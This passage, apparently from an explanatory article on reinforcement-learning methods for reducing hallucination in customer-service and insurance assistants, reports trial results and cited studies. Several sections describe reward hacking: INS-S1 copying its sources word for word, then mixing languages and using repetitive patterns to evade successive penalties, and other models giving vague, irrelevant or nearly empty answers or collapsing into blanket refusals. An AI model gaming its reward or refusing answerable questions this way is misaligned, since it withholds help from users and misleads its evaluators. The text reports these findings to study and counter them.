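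The final GRPO agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5 percent of cases, compared with 80.4 percent for the supervised fine-tuned version. Part of the reason may be that the supervised version handed over or left about a third of the conversations, which is sometimes the right response. The GRPO agent tried to answer many more of them. Starting GRPO from the supervised version gave a compromise: an 8.6 percent rate became 9.4 percent, and intent match rose to 74.2 percent.

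### Results with real customers

Stoianov and colleagues then compared several agents in a nine-day trial with 19,118 customers. Experts reviewed 800 conversations from each trained agent without knowing which agent had written them. Unsupported factual claims appeared in 5.0 percent of the supervised agent's answers and 0.6 percent of the GRPO agent's. Critical errors in the advice occurred in 3.1 percent of the supervised agent's conversations and 0.9 percent of the GRPO agent's. The expert review is stronger evidence than the 500-conversation test, where GPT-5.5 was the judge in both training and evaluation.

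The trial also showed that a judge model's preferences can be a misleading measure of helpfulness. The judge preferred the answers of another GRPO agent, which had learned to imitate the structure and tone of human replies, in 74.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. But with customers, that agent closed only 78.6 percent of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4 percent for the final agent.

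The company then ran an eight-day A/B test, randomly assigning customers to the final agent or its existing bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Existing bot | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer returned within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| At least one mistake in the advice | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average customer satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

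Human operators also spent 30.4 percent less time per customer. The small fall in satisfaction was not statistically significant. The fall in repeat contacts suggests that the agent wasn't just closing conversations without solving customers' problems.

The A/B test can't show how much the reward contributed, because the existing bot was a decision tree with prewritten replies, and the new agent also had a different model, better documents and new tools. The comparison with the supervised agent is fairer, and the gain in closed conversations there was only about two percentage points (84.4 against 82.2 percent). Neither trial included an agent trained with DPO.

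In the first 25 days after the company deployed the agent, reviewers still found a mistake in its advice in 12.1 percent of 13,615 consultations.

### An insurance model that copied its sources

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained an insurance model called INS-S1 in versions with 32 and 235 billion parameters. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model exploited one part of its reward. The researchers used HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, to penalise content that the source text didn't support.

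The model began to copy the source word for word, which avoided the penalty because copied text is always supported. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for long overlaps with the source, and the model got around it by mixing Chinese and English. When they penalised mixed languages, the model began to use repetitive sentence patterns, so they added a fourth penalty for those.

Copying a rule is less dangerous than inventing one, but it can be useless. If a Cedar member asked about referrals and the assistant pasted in the physical-therapy rule, the reply would contain nothing false but wouldn't answer the question.

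The 32-billion-parameter version of INS-S1 had a hallucination rate of 0.6 percent on Vectara's summarisation test, compared with 2.8 percent for Qwen3-32B. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the penalty, because INS-S1 also went through extensive supervised fine-tuning, including examples of declining when evidence was missing, and a separate judge model rewarded faithfulness to the source. In an experiment on Qwen3-14B, the supervised examples alone raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4.

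HHEM also supplied both the training signal and the test result. A model that learned to satisfy HHEM would score well even if its answers contained errors HHEM misses. A fair test would be to train two copies of the model that differ only in the penalty, then have people or another detector check their answers to insurance questions.

### All-or-nothing rewards in small models

The best evidence for models below 10 billion parameters comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a much simpler reward. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each whole answer with web pages on the topic. The reward was 1 if this judge found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

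They compared this with GRPO with the share of supported claims as the reward, and with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on answers selected by a similar claim score. In the table, "long" is the average share of false claims in longer texts, and "short" is the average share of short factual questions answered wrongly.

| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 4B, long | 4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
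| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| GRPO, all or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

GRPO beat DPO even when both relied on claim scores, which suggests that sampling fresh answers during training helped. DPO used only one fixed set of pairs, so repeating it with new pairs might have narrowed the gap.

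The claims that the 8-billion-parameter model left out were mostly false. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, it learned to abstain on 55.2 percent of questions, and its share of correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent.

These models answered from memory, so the results don't show how well the method would work for an assistant that reads a plan document. Without changes, the all-or-nothing reward would also fail to penalise Cedar's main problem, invented rules. Nothing in Cedar's three rules contradicts "You need a referral, valid for 90 days", so that answer would earn a 1, the same as an honest abstention. Cedar would have to give 0 to any answer containing a rule the document doesn't support.

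### Vague answers and irrelevant facts

A model can raise its share of supported claims without becoming more useful. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for that share led to true but irrelevant statements and to vague, general ones. For example, if a member asks what a specialist visit costs, Cedar's assistant could reply, "Costs depend on the terms of your plan," which is true but doesn't tell the member about the $40. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewarding the share of supported claims lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on general chat from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9.

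A model can exploit the all-or-nothing reward in a different way, by giving short, uninformative answers. This happened when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was too weak, and tripling the penalty prevented it. Stoianov and colleagues had no such penalty and relied on coverage to discourage empty replies.

Another remedy is to reward relevance directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that when the reward had no relevance term, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5 percent of the time. With the term, the judge preferred them 54.4 percent of the time, and precision was 23.1 percentage points higher than before training. But when the researchers gave much more weight to the number of supported facts, the preference rate fell to 45.7 percent, even though the model stated 88 percent more facts.

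Amatya and colleagues are much more sceptical about such gains. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and tested them all in the same way. None substantially improved on the original model. The model trained with one method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies because it had learned to give extremely short answers, averaging 0.4 supported claims each.

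Amatya and colleagues also found that GRPO-style training and methods like DPO performed about equally well, which conflicts with the results of Chen and colleagues. The results may differ because Amatya and colleagues did not test the all-or-nothing reward, trained each model only once, and used less training than the original papers. Their first reproduction of the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used a tenth of the original number of steps. Their results are a good reason to distrust published gains, but they don't show that the methods fail with the full amount of training.

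They also found irrelevant facts in 36 percent of the biographies that method produced and describe this as gaming. The other methods that produced long answers included irrelevant facts at least as often, so the reward did not prevent them but may not have caused them.

### When the checker is wrong

GRPO trains the model to produce answers the checker scores highly, so the checker's mistakes affect what the model learns. If Cedar's checker misses invented deadlines, an answer with one gets as much reward as an honest answer, or more if the deadline makes it seem complete. If the checker wrongly flags a real benefit as invented, the assistant learns to leave that benefit out.

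Amatya and colleagues checked 300 verdicts from VeriScore, a system that splits answers into claims and searches the web for support. Where two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. A reward based on it would often punish true statements. Switching the evidence for biographies from web searches to Wikipedia articles lowered measured precision by about 20 points, far more than any training method had changed it.

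Cedar's plan document is short, which should make false alarms rarer, and Cedar may not need a judge model to check amounts and names. In *Dynamic Semantic Tags Reduce Hallucinations in Small-LLM Post-Training*, Vidyarthi, Pimpalgaonkar and colleagues built a model that explains credit-card recommendations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to put a label around every card name, fee and interest rate it writes. An ordinary program then compares each labelled value with the card's data and rejects the answer if they differ.

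The share of correct card names rose from 76.2 to 100 percent, and the share of correct fees from 95.1 to 99.2 percent. The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on artificial examples rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers also optimised the prompt, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers varied the fees in the examples because most real cards have no annual fee, and a model trained on real records learned to assume $0.

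The same comparison could supply part of a GRPO reward. It would always catch "$30" for a specialist visit if the assistant labelled the amount, but it would miss the invented referral because Cedar's data contains no referral rule to compare it with.

### Whether a small model samples enough good answers

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group. If all eight answers to the dermatologist question invent a referral, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, so the model doesn't change. For the same reason, PPO failed to teach prajwal55's tiny model to decline.

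Reinforcement learning can make a good answer more common even if the model rarely gives it at first. The published figures for Qwen3-8B imply that it abstained on about 1 percent of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before training, and on 27.5 percent after GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward. At a rate of 1 percent, about one in 13 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. If the rate were one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 would, and Cedar would do better to fine-tune on some examples of abstention first.

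Partial credit also provides a signal when every answer contains an invented claim. An answer that invents only a referral scores higher than one that also invents an expiry date, so the model can improve in stages. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) extends partial credit to a model's reasoning text. It checks each reasoning sentence against the evidence and adds the average result to the reward for the final answer. The drawback of partial credit is that GRPO reinforces a flawed answer as long as it scores above the group's average. Once better answers become common, GRPO penalises the flawed one, whereas a fixed DPO pair would continue to favour it.

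Correct answers can also be too rare to offset the penalty for wrong ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with the kind of penalty that a confidence threshold sets. The model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so answering increased its average reward only if the penalty was below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to claim ignorance and answered at most 3 percent of the test problems, though it could presumably have solved many of the others. With a penalty of about 3, slightly above the limit, it kept answering. That was a single run, but the researchers saw similar recoveries in other tasks, where the model improved quickly enough during training for honest attempts to increase its average reward.

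The penalty of 9 corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, which Cedar might reasonably choose for scoring finished models. Using it from the start of training could teach a small model that often misreads the plan to refuse to say how many physical-therapy visits the plan covers. KnowRL, another method Amatya and colleagues tested, similarly collapsed into refusals when they left out its initial supervised fine-tuning. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model that is right less than two thirds of the time scores higher by always abstaining.

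Bottman and Oblomkov suggest improving a model under a lenient reward before making the reward stricter. They tested this on logic problems with a three-billion-parameter model, which had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given rules. The model always received a modest reward for claiming that the conclusion followed. It received a larger reward for showing that the conclusion didn't follow, but only if a program accepted the argument. When the model was trained with these rewards from the start, the share of false conclusions it identified fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to between 20 and 47 percent. When it was first trained with a reward given only for valid arguments, the share stayed at 67 percent or above in all three runs.
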